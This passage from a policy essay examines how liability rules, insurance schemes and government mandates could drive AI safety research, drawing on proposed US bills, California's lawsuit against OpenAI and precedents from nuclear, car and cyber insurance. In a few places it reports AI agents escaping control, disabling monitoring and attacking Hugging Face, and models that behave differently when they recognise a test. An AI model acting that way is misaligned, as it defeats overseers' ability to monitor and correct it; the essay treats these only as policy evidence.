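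which matches the expected harm from the disaster. The developer would then have a reason to study the weakness before either accident happened. Under this proposal, an accident that revealed nothing about catastrophic risk, such as a chatbot's libel, would not attract the extra damages.

The scheme depends on small accidents being much more common than disasters. If a small accident and a disaster each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, the award would have to be $1 trillion, which the developer couldn't pay either. Some disasters may also come without warning.

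The awards would also be hard to calculate. If one expert put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 1,000, they would recommend awards of $10 billion and $100 billion, and no record of past disasters could show which was right. A regulator deciding how much safety to require would need similar estimates, but it can revise a rule every year, whereas one jury's guess could bankrupt a company.

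American constitutional law is another obstacle to Weil's proposal. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and the award in the example is 500 times the bank's loss. In 1993 the Court did uphold a $10 million punitive award where the actual loss was $19,000, partly because the fraud could have done much more harm. But that company had acted in bad faith, and Weil's proposal would also punish developers that had not.

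The most worrying objection to Weil's proposal is that developers would hide near misses. A company facing a $10 billion penalty for a small accident would have a strong reason to settle quietly with the victim or avoid searching its logs. The proposal would therefore work better alongside a duty to report incidents, with a severe penalty for concealing them.

### Opposing bills

American lawmakers disagree about whether developers should face more liability or less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which includes 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model had acted autonomously. The institute's *Holding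 AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (July 2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence when only the developers have access to the evidence.

The bill would reward research into new precautions, but it doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem. It covers the largest harms, which companies are least able to pay for, and doesn't require developers to hold insurance or show that they could pay.

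The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would apply to smaller harms too. It would classify frontier models as products, so that people injured by a defective model could sue its developer, as they can sue the maker of a defective car. Courts would consider the developer's testing and security, and whether people could realistically stop the model. Following the state of the art would not be a complete defence, which gives developers some reason to do research that goes beyond it. Developers would also have to keep test results and incident reports for at least six years, and if they failed to produce them, a court could assume that the missing records were unfavourable to them. That would make it riskier for a company to avoid looking for problems.

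The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a federal bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, takes a similar approach. It would let individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general sue in federal court over defective design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about a product. According to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, developers would also be strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products.

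By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill (SB 3444), would have protected developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. It covered disasters in which a model helped someone create or use a weapon of mass destruction, or did something itself that would be a crime if a human did it. A developer would be protected if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published and followed a safety protocol, and had published a report on its tests. It could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models.

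The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, danger thresholds and safeguards, but the bill did not set a minimum level of safety. If the developer in the first example had promised only the known monitor, it would have had no legal reason to invent the second. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that conditional shields like this one could stop safety practice from improving while the field is still young. Other developers could have learned something from the protocols and test summaries, but companies could have removed trade secrets first.

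OpenAI supported SB 3444, a state bill to limit liability for catastrophic AI harm. A spokesperson said the approach focused on serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). OpenAI also warned against a patchwork of state rules.

None of the four bills is known to have become law:

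| Bill | When the developer would pay | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Whenever its model causes catastrophic harm | Model text for states |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | When a defective model causes harm | Model text for states |
| AI LEAD Act | When a defective or unreasonably dangerous system causes harm | Sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025, with no further action by June 2026 |
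| SB 3444 | For the disasters it covers, only if the developer was reckless, meant the harm or missed the conditions | Sent back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 |

BillTrack50 lists the status of the federal bill, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) lists that of the Illinois bill. Illinois instead passed a different law, which requires large developers to have independent audits. ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 6 July. According to The X Radio, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation, and private citizens have no right to sue under it.

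The attack on Hugging Face gave federal lawmakers a new reason to act. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley argued that companies should pay when they recklessly build AI agents that do serious damage (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). He and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced a bill on civil and criminal liability for AI hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so a rule limited to reckless design would give developers less reason to invent precautions than either rule in the first example. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified, urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

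Rozen (2026) reports in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that negotiators were also discussing a federal duty for developers to design products with the aim of preventing "catastrophic risks". Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would override state AI laws. If a state adopted one of the model bills, Congress might therefore replace it with a weaker rule.

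### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is testing what existing law can do. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous, and had done so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped.

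The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not for negligence or under strict liability. This avoids a weakness of ordinary damages claims. The attack did little measurable harm (the agents gained access to five customer datasets), so even full compensation might have cost OpenAI very little.

The possible penalty is hard to predict because it depends on how a court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation, as well as restitution and any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it counted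 a misleading safety claim once for each of a million users, the penalties would total $5 billion.

A court order could matter more than financial penalties. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An order to isolate test models properly would reduce risk even if OpenAI could easily afford the penalties. But it would mostly require known precautions and would bind only OpenAI.

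OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the technical reports it had published since the attack. But some of its disclosures are now part of the case against it. Boone writes that Bonta cited OpenAI's report that its agents could disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. This may make other developers' lawyers more wary of publishing similar findings.

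Florida's earlier suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, filed in June 2026, makes more traditional claims, including negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The suit concerns ChatGPT's effects on the public, including addiction among minors. A ruling on those claims could help establish how ordinary liability law applies to chatbots, but it would offer less guidance on agents that attack strangers.

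### What liability did to research in other industries

Nobody has measured how liability affects AI safety research, but economists have studied manufacturers and medical companies. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturers that faced different liability costs. At the average cost in their sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15 per cent. Liability increased this spending at low and moderate costs but reduced it at very high ones. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if companies were trying to avoid lawsuits over unsafe designs.

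The study measured all product research, not just safety research, and manufacturers with high liability costs may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their research.

In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo sought better evidence of cause and effect by studying American states that limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. Patents for medical devices fell by more than a tenth on average, mainly among inventors in the states that changed their laws. The fall was largest in fields where doctors were most likely to face lawsuits, probably because doctors who fear being sued want devices that make mistakes less likely, and inventors respond to that demand.

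If the same is true of AI, businesses that are liable for what a model does will pay its developer more for safety. The model bill on catastrophic harm, however, would exempt these businesses from its strict liability, although they could still be sued under other laws. The exemption is fair to a small shop that can't inspect a model, but it may make large corporate customers less demanding about safety.

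A second study by Galasso and Luo, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), shows how liability can drive useful products off the market. A small manufacturer of jaw implants went bankrupt around 1990 after its product injured patients. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants because the revenue was too small to justify the risk. Patents for implants fell by roughly a third relative to patents for other medical technologies, while the suppliers' patenting hardly changed. Congress gave the suppliers legal protection in 1998.

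Accidents can fall because a company makes its product safer or because it stops selling the product. Suppose an AI product earns its developer $15 million, is worth another $40 million to customers beyond what they pay, and causes $20 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $5 million by selling the product, so it would withdraw it. Society would avoid $20 million of harm but lose $55 million of benefits. If the developer could instead spend $8 million on a design that cut the harm to $5 million, it would make a $2 million profit and keep selling. Withdrawal would still look like the better result in a study that counted only accidents.

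Withdrawing a product is sometimes the right decision. If the expected harm were $100 million and no safer design existed, society would be better off without the product. Porcaro argues for strict liability for advanced AI on these grounds, since he thinks nobody can fully remove its risks to digital infrastructure.

Another paper by Galasso and Luo, *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), looks at safety research more directly. After reports in late 2009 that CT scanners had given patients too much radiation, companies patented more technology to reduce exposure. Galasso and Luo attribute this to buyers' greater awareness of the risk, so it isn't clear how much liability contributed. The case still suggests that companies can respond to a well-publicised danger with safer designs when they know how to measure the problem, as they did with radiation. Nobody can reliably measure whether an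 AI model is likely to deceive its developer.

### Open models and small firms

A developer that releases a model's weights lets anyone run and modify it. The developer can't monitor how people use the copies, add safeguards to them or withdraw them. The Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophic harm would therefore make the developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that any copy or modified version causes within five years of release. The argument for this rule is that a developer should consider the possible damage before making a release it can't reverse.

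The argument against strict liability is that the developer often gives the model away and so earns nothing from most users to cover the risk. Liability might then stop open releases without making them safer. That would hurt outside safety researchers, who need models they can inspect and modify. Kahn lists the threat to open-source AI as one of the main drawbacks of strict liability. He also warns that it could push AI companies into their customers' markets, presumably because a developer liable for every use of its model would rather control those uses itself.

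A liability rule could treat open models differently depending on how dangerous they are. The catastrophic-harm bill covers a developer only if it has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and controls a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. This would spare most small developers. The bill also exempts universities and unaffiliated businesses that only use a frontier model.

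The institute's product liability bill is harder on small firms. It covers a company that meets either the computing threshold or the capability test, so a firm that maintained a dangerous model without training it could be covered. It also makes businesses that distribute or use a defective model jointly liable if they helped cause the harm, so a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. If a developer and a small software company jointly caused $50 million of harm and the developer went bankrupt, the software company could owe all of it.

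Small firms can't be exempt from every rule, because the judgment-proof problem is worst for them. A start-up with $5 million and a dangerous model has little to lose in court. If only large companies faced serious liability, they might also leave risky work to firms with few assets. The catastrophic-harm bill would block one version of this. It covers affiliates whose AI work is under common management, so a developer could not escape coverage by moving a dangerous project into a subsidiary with few assets that it still ran.

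### A reason to use findings, but not to share them

Strict liability gives a developer an incentive to make its own models safer, but not to prevent a rival's accidents. This is why no single developer in the earlier example would pay for the whole $12 million project, even under full liability.

Strict liability gives rivals a reason to use shared findings and help pay for them. A negligence rule can have a similar effect once a precaution is well known, because any developer that ignores it risks losing in court. However, neither rule compensates the first developer for publishing, and Bonta's use of OpenAI's research shows that publishing can hurt a developer.

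Joint liability could encourage a developer to share some safety knowledge with companies that build on its model, though not with rivals that have separate models. Under the catastrophic-harm bill, if one frontier developer built on another's model and caused a disaster, a victim could collect the full damages from either. The original developer would then have a reason to warn the other about weaknesses and help fix them.

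Legislatures could reduce the legal risk of publishing safety research. American courts already bar plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so that companies don't delay repairs for fear of being sued. A similar rule could stop plaintiffs from using a developer's published safety findings to prove negligence. The rule should not protect a developer that reports a serious danger and then does nothing about it, because victims would otherwise lose some of their best evidence.

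## Can insurance turn liability into shared safety research?

An insurer that covers several developers pays for accidents at all of them, so it can gain from safety research that no single developer would fund. But insurance can make developers less careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents.

### Why an insurer might pay for research

Under full liability, the $12 million project in the earlier example would save each of four developers $10 million, so none of them would pay for it alone. If all four bought insurance for their whole liability from one company, the project would cut that insurer's expected claims by $40 million. The insurer would therefore gain by paying for the project, even if it covered only two of the developers.

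An insured developer would have little reason to spend the further $3 million needed to build the finding into its model, because the insurer would pay for any harm. The insurer can address this by refusing to cover developers that don't use the finding.

The same logic applied to fire insurance in the 18th century. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, in Philadelphia, where wooden houses stood close together. According to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, the insurer encouraged people to build in brick, spread fire-prevention practices and improved firefighters' equipment. A homeowner who bought a better fire engine would mostly have protected the neighbours, but an insurer that covered the whole street would have got the full benefit. Trout (2026) applies this argument to AI in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical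 for AI Governance*.

Competition between insurers can undo the incentive, because insurers can free-ride on each other's research just as developers can. Suppose the $40 million in savings arrives evenly over five years, and the developers renew their policies every year. After the first year, a second insurer that paid nothing for the research can offer the now-safer developers lower premiums. The first insurer must match the offer or lose its customers, so it keeps only $8 million of the savings and loses $4 million on the project. The legal scholars Abraham and Schwarcz make this objection in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), which Trout discusses at length.

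An insurer without competitors avoids the problem. So does a mutual, because its policyholders own it and receive the savings as lower premiums. But neither has much reason to share the finding with developers it doesn't cover.

### What the insurer can't see

People often take less care when someone else bears the loss, which economists call moral hazard. The earlier example of a developer under strict liability shows how moral hazard could affect safety research. In that example, a known monitor costing $10 million cut the expected damage from $50 million to $20 million, and spending another $8 million to invent a second monitor cut it to $5 million.

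If an insurer can check which monitors the developer runs, it can set the premium at $50 million, $20 million or $5 million accordingly. The developer then has the same reason to invent the second monitor as it had without insurance. If the insurer can't check, it has to charge the same premium whichever monitors the developer runs, and a fully insured developer gains nothing from either monitor.

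The usual remedy is to leave part of each loss with the customer. In this example, the developer buys the known monitor if it bears more than a third of the damage, but invents the new one only if it bears more than 53 per cent. At 40 per cent, it would keep using the known monitor and stop looking for a better one.

Evidence from car insurance supports both halves of this argument. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found that wider insurance coverage led to more traffic deaths. But in a more recent study that Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30 per cent safer. An insurer can learn a lot about a driver from how hard they brake, but it has no comparable measure for a new AI model.

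### Which problems can insurance correct?

Insurance reduces harm on balance only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard. In a 2025 framework, Trout first asks why companies take too little care without insurance and whether an insurer could help, and then whether the insurer is likely to try.

| Why developers may take too little care | How an insurer could help | How serious Trout thinks this is in frontier AI |
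|---|---|---|
| They can't pay for a disaster | Charge for the risk in advance | Mainly a problem for start-ups |
| Research is expensive and helps rivals | Pay once for research that all its customers use | Serious |
| They are racing for customers | Set a minimum standard for all of them | Serious |
| One company's disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation | Inspect every company | Serious |
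| Founders are overconfident | Put a price on disasters they ignore | Serious |
| They expect a government rescue | Pay part of the cost instead | Uncertain |

These problems are worst for rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, so Trout expects less from insurance against faults that harm customers.

The first row surprised Trout, who had previously treated companies' inability to pay as the main reason to require insurance. Trout estimates that the insurance market could cover a single company for at most about $20 billion. In 2025, a loss of that size seemed enough to bankrupt several AI start-ups, and possibly Anthropic. Anthropic now has several times that amount available, so a $20 billion policy would add little to what people harmed by the company could collect.

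The type of customer affects how hard an insurer tries to prevent losses. Frontier developers look like promising customers because there are few of them and they can produce detailed records. People in the insurance industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get much more attention than smaller ones.

How insurers respond also depends on the type of risk. They often enter a new market by selling small policies and using the resulting claims to work out the right price. They can't wait for a catastrophe to do this, so they must either study its causes in advance or refuse to cover it. They also struggle with harm that appears decades later, as asbestos disease did, and with criminals who change their methods.

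Some of the best evidence comes from pollution. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) found that leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20 per cent after an American state replaced its public clean-up fund with private insurance priced according to each owner's risk. Boomhower (2019) found that after Texas required oil and gas producers to carry insurance or a similar guarantee, small producers' environmental records improved substantially, though they also produced less. Trout notes that insurance against small, frequent pollution has sometimes made that pollution worse.

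Most of the success stories Trout found involve mutuals, whose members can put pressure on one another. Insurers with few competitors also tend to invest more in prevention. Under negligence law, however, a monopoly insurer might avoid research into better precautions, because a court could then expect all its customers to use them. Strict liability removes this reason.

### What nuclear insurers achieved

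Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring a few companies against a rare disaster. In the 1950s, American power companies refused to build reactors without insurance, and insurers would not offer enough. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor owners to carry insurance, promised government money for damage above the private coverage, and capped total liability. Insurers pooled their resources in what is now American Nuclear Insurers.

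In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a charge on the industry. If an accident costs more than the reactor's policy covers (now $500 million), the owners of all the other reactors must help pay, up to about $158 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe nearly $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant. With more than 90 reactors in the scheme, the charge could raise roughly $15 billion.

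American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers who inspect plants and set a safety rating that affects the premium. Trout reports that these ratings agree fairly well with the regulator's assessments. The insurers also seem to have estimated the overall risk better than the government did. Their premiums around 1981 implied one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while an official study had estimated one per 20,000 years. A later analysis of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

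The Three Mile Island nuclear plant had liability insurance, but accurate pricing did not prevent its partial meltdown in 1979. We can't know how many accidents there would have been without insurance. After the meltdown, power companies realised that one careless operator could turn the public against all of them. Later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants, conducts research and shares lessons from incidents.

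Reddy, writing about insurance and AI liability, says the institute emerged partly because operators knew they could be charged for one another's negligence. This seems to have been a minor reason, since the shared charge had already been law for four years when the institute was founded and was only $5 million per reactor. Trout similarly concludes that the prospect of sharing a bill after an accident was not enough to make the companies organise.

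The industry also formed a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sells policies only to members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. But the mutual mainly covers damage to the owners' own plants. Regulators require at least $1.06 billion of insurance to stabilise and clean up each site. Owners want to protect their own reactors anyway, so this success may not carry over to a mutual that pays for harm to strangers.

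American nuclear plants did become much more reliable, running at less than 60 per cent of their capacity in 1980 and about 90 per cent in the early 2000s. We can't credit insurance with this improvement, because regulators also tightened their rules after the accident and changes in the electricity market rewarded reliable plants. Every American operator also joined the institute, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

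The institute also relied on the regulator. It usually worked through peer pressure, but in one case it passed damaging information about a plant owner to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and two of the owner's top executives lost their jobs. It keeps its plant ratings mostly private, so knowledge spreads within the industry but not to the public.

### Crash tests that everyone can see

Car insurers have shared more of what they learn. In 1959 three insurance associations that represented about 80 per cent of the American market founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The institute crash-tests cars and publishes ratings that any driver or manufacturer can use. Trout points out that a few insurers can organise such research more easily than millions of drivers can, and have more reason to publish it than competing carmakers do.

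Publishing the ratings helps the insurers, because the ratings reduce claims only if people buy safer cars. The insurers all cover much the same models, so they all gain when a design improves.

The ratings seem to measure real differences. Cars with headlights the institute rated good had 19 per cent fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile at night than cars with headlights it rated poor. Some of this gap may reflect who buys which cars. Government tests, regulation and ordinary competition have also made cars safer, so the general fall in road deaths can't be attributed to the ratings alone.

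An AI insurer could publish similar tests for common failures, such as agents that obey instructions hidden in web pages. A rating for catastrophic risk would be harder to produce, because car insurers can compare their test results with millions of real crashes, while AI insurers have no disasters to learn from. Trout also warns that cooperation like that behind the crash-testing institute is unusual among insurers.

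### A mutual owned by AI developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, September 2026) proposes that frontier developers form a mutual insurer with their own money at stake. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research. Dattani, Trout and Kvist think courts are too slow to do this work and that most lawsuits end in settlements instead of expert investigations.

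All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells standards and insurance for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). The company could benefit if governments made insurance part of AI regulation. Trout reports finishing the research behind the 2025 framework before joining the company, which did not pay for it.

In the 2025 framework, Trout suggested requiring each frontier developer to carry at least $2 billion of insurance against specified catastrophes, which gives an idea of how much money a mutual might need. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the maximum payout for much smaller policies. At 10 per cent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue.

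If four developers joined, the mutual would collect $800 million a year in premiums and take two and a half years to collect enough for one full claim. The members would therefore have to put in money at the start, perhaps $500 million each, or promise to pay after an accident, as nuclear reactor owners do. Even $2 billion might not be enough, because if attackers exploited the same weakness in all four companies' models, the claims could reach $8 billion. An ordinary insurer spreads its risk over thousands of unrelated customers, which a mutual with four members can't do.

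The research budget could be large compared with the voluntary pooled funds. Spending 5 per cent of the mutual's premiums on research would provide $40 million a year, more than the whole Alignment Project. If the law required developers to join, none could leave the others to pay. But they might cut their own safety teams. Trout also doubts that a mutual would fund entirely new ways of building AI. It would be more likely to fund work on today's products, such as methods for controlling untrustworthy agents or testing for dangerous capabilities.

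A mutual would also have no financial reason to prevent damage above the policy limit. Suppose a research project could cut the damage from a disaster from $100 billion to $10 billion. If the policy paid at most $2 billion, the mutual would owe $2 billion either way. The project would be worth funding only if it also made the disaster less likely, or if the members cared about the rest of the damage for other reasons.

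Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that letting developers choose their own safety auditors creates a conflict of interest, whereas an insurer backs its assessment with its own capital. A mutual insurer would only partly resolve this conflict, because the companies it assessed would also own it. Each member would want the others to be careful, but all might prefer a standard that didn't slow them down. Outside directors and a regulator with the power to reject weak standards would help.

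Developers may not form a mutual voluntarily. The largest could insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that covers only its parent. A captive has no more reason to fund shared research than its parent does, so Trout would not let captives satisfy the insurance requirement. If developers failed to form a mutual, Trout would have the government require insurers to create a joint pool, which would probably charge more than a mutual.

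### Making rivals pay the rest of the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes another way to give developers a stake in one another's safety. If one frontier firm caused a disaster and could not pay all the damages, the others would have to pay the rest. This would compensate more victims and give the firms a reason to monitor one another.

Suppose a small developer with $5 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $35 billion disaster. Its three larger rivals would owe the remaining $30 billion, or $10 billion each. A yearly inspection would cost $60 million and halve the chance of disaster. The table shows what each company would save on average, in millions of dollars.

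| Company | Expected saving without shared liability | Expected saving with shared liability |
|---|---|---|
| Small developer | 25 | 25 |
| Each of the three rivals | 0 | 50 |
| All four together | 25 | 175 |

Nobody would pay for the inspection without shared liability. If the three rivals shared liability, each could pay $20 million towards the inspection and save $50 million. None would pay the whole $60 million alone, so they would still need to agree on how to share the cost. A mutual could collect the money from all of them. According to a summary in Oxford Law Blogs (2025), many of the largest American law firms already insure themselves through mutuals, even though they compete for clients and could buy commercial insurance.

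Shared liability could also reward developers for giving their findings away. Suppose one of the large rivals already has a safety method that would halve the small developer's risk. The rival would save $50 million by sharing the method, so it should share it unless secrecy is worth more. Under ordinary strict liability, the rival would not get this saving.

The proposal's main weakness, as the table also shows, is that the small developer has no more reason to be careful than before. It still expects to save only $25 million by halving the risk, and other companies pay for the rest of the harm it causes. Its rivals therefore need a way to make it accept an inspection and fix any problems they find. Giving competitors that power could raise the same antitrust problems as a standard written by the largest developers. The scheme also can't collect more than the companies' combined assets,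 and it might not reach a foreign developer.

### The warning from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking and other computer failures, so it may be the best guide to how ordinary insurers would treat AI. As Trout explains, Schwarcz and Wolff found in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that cyber insurers have trouble judging how well a particular company protects itself. Insurers instead rely heavily on things that are easy to check, such as a company's size and industry. A company that spends millions on an unusual new defence may therefore get no discount for it.

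Insurers can make money without making their customers much safer. In 2017 two large cyberattacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only about 32 per cent of their premiums that year. Low payout limits and policies that exclude major disasters explain part of this, and accurate pricing across the whole market may also have contributed.

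Insurers' response to cyberattacks is even more worrying for shared research. Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers help customers hire lawyers who keep damaging information private. This can reduce what the customer pays in court, but it also prevents others from learning how the attack happened. An AI insurer could do the same after a near miss, especially under negligence law.

Cyber insurers have had some success in getting companies to adopt known precautions. Many refuse to cover a company unless its staff log in with a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to their phone. Trout argues that AI insurers could likewise require protections against hidden instructions. Even crude premiums might discourage developers from releasing risky products too widely. But neither adopting protections nor limiting releases pays for research into unsolved problems.

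The evidence therefore favours a specialised mutual insurer over an ordinary competitive insurance market. A mutual could hire engineers from its members and share what they learned from incidents. It would still need legal protection for honest incident reports, or its members' lawyers might advise them to write as little as possible.

### Insurers that won't cover AI

More insurers are excluding AI risks, which leaves them no reason to reduce those risks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy changes to build a stronger market. Allen's main concern is that companies will be slower to adopt AI if they can't insure it. Specialist insurers have begun to fill some of the gaps, but Trout found in 2025 that their products covered only small and medium accidents. Existing policies almost always excluded damage from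 failures of critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

Anthropic's prospectus warns that a catastrophe could exceed what the insurance industry can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Insurance also didn't cover all of the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Sellers adds that Anthropic has promised some compensation without an upper limit. If customers who can't buy insurance demand more promises like this, they will push the risk back onto developers. That could give developers a stronger reason to prevent harm from their own models, but it wouldn't create an insurer with an interest in the safety of all developers' models.

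Insurance may be possible even without past disasters to learn from. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then withdrew or raised their prices sharply. The government later agreed to share large losses, and insurers began to model attacks that had never happened. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) suggests that the government make insurers price hypothetical AI disasters too. This could reveal neglected dangers, though the probabilities would still be partly guesswork.

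Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put up, say, $500 million and earn interest on it. If a specified disaster happens, the money pays for the damage and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back when the bond expires. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has used such bonds to insure against earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that they could cover extreme AI risks and push developers to adopt tougher safety standards.

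If investors demanded 10 per cent a year from a careless developer and 6 per cent from a careful one, the careful developer would save $20 million a year on a $500 million bond. But investors would need a reliable way to tell the two apart, and the contract would have to define an AI disaster clearly enough to avoid years of argument. The bonds also give investors little reason to fund research themselves. An investor who owned 1 per cent of the bond would pay the full cost of a safety project but get only 1 per cent of the reduction in expected losses.

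## What happens when government requires safety spending or safety results?

A government can also require developers to spend a minimum share of their budgets on safety research, require them to reach a set level of safety, or offer privileges, such as access to public contracts, to those that meet a standard. Requiring a level of safety gives developers the strongest reason to invent new precautions, but only if the government can measure whether they reach it.

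### A minimum share of the budget

In a 2024 paper in Science, Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety.

No law seems to have adopted the idea of a minimum for safety spending. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) lists the main duties in the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and none requires one. The closest later proposal is Dean and Larsen's plan for moving computing power, which in their example would still give only 11 per cent to research that doesn't advance capabilities.

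A developer can comply with a spending rule by paying for research that finds nothing, or by relabeling other work as safety research. A one-third rule would require the developer in the earlier example, which has 100 units of computing power, to devote almost 19 more units to safety research under the narrowest definition, but only 4 more under the broadest.

The rule would also act as a tax on capability research. If a developer has to spend $1 on safety for every $2 it spends on other research, each extra dollar of capability research costs it $1.50. That might slow the race even if the safety research achieved little.

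A legal minimum may lead companies that were doing more to cut back. Since 2014 India has told large companies to spend 2 per cent of their profits on social causes or explain why they haven't. The economists Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna found that companies below 2 per cent raised their spending, while large companies above it reduced theirs.

### A required result

American limits on car exhaust show that a required result can force companies to adopt technology they don't yet have. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the four largest carmakers of holding back pollution controls. The next year, Congress ordered deep cuts in three pollutants but let the companies choose the technology. The law set a fine of up to $10,000 for each car that broke the limits, more than most cars cost at the time.

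| Pollutant | Required cut | Deadline (model year) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 90% | 1975 | Full limit applied from 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 90% | 1975 | Full limit applied from 1981, with exceptions for some models |
| Nitrogen oxides | 90% | 1976 | Congress relaxed the cut to about 75%, which applied from 1981 |

The carmakers said they could not meet the deadlines. In 1973, after a court told it to reconsider, the Environmental Protection Agency gave them another year and set weaker temporary limits. Those limits were still strict enough that most new cars in the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, which turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones. The threat of fines was probably too large to be credible, since no government wanted to shut down the car industry. But the companies still had to develop something, and they eventually made the emissions cuts.

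Outside suppliers such as Corning and Engelhard made key parts of the converters and could sell them to several carmakers. Requiring AI developers to achieve a safety result could create a similar market for safety research. In the earlier example of the $12 million project, a rival without liability would lose $1 million by using the finding, even if it were free. If using the finding let the rival avoid a $10 million penalty for missing a required standard, the rival would instead gain $9 million. It would then pay for a licence, as it would under full liability.

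Requiring safety results depends on having a reliable test. Officials can measure a car's emissions directly, but companies have still cheated. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise official tests and cut their emissions during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. An AI model might also recognise a test and behave differently during it, even if nobody programmed it to. A government could reasonably set limits for failures that testers can reproduce, such as agents obeying hidden instructions, but it has no measure of deception comparable to grams of pollutant per mile.

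### Public contracts as a reward

Governments can use their own purchases to encourage a standard. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard, which required them to switch to a low-power mode when idle. The federal government was the world's largest computer buyer, and manufacturers soon made the feature common. But office surveys later found that many of the machines had the low-power mode switched off, so they met the standard without saving the electricity.

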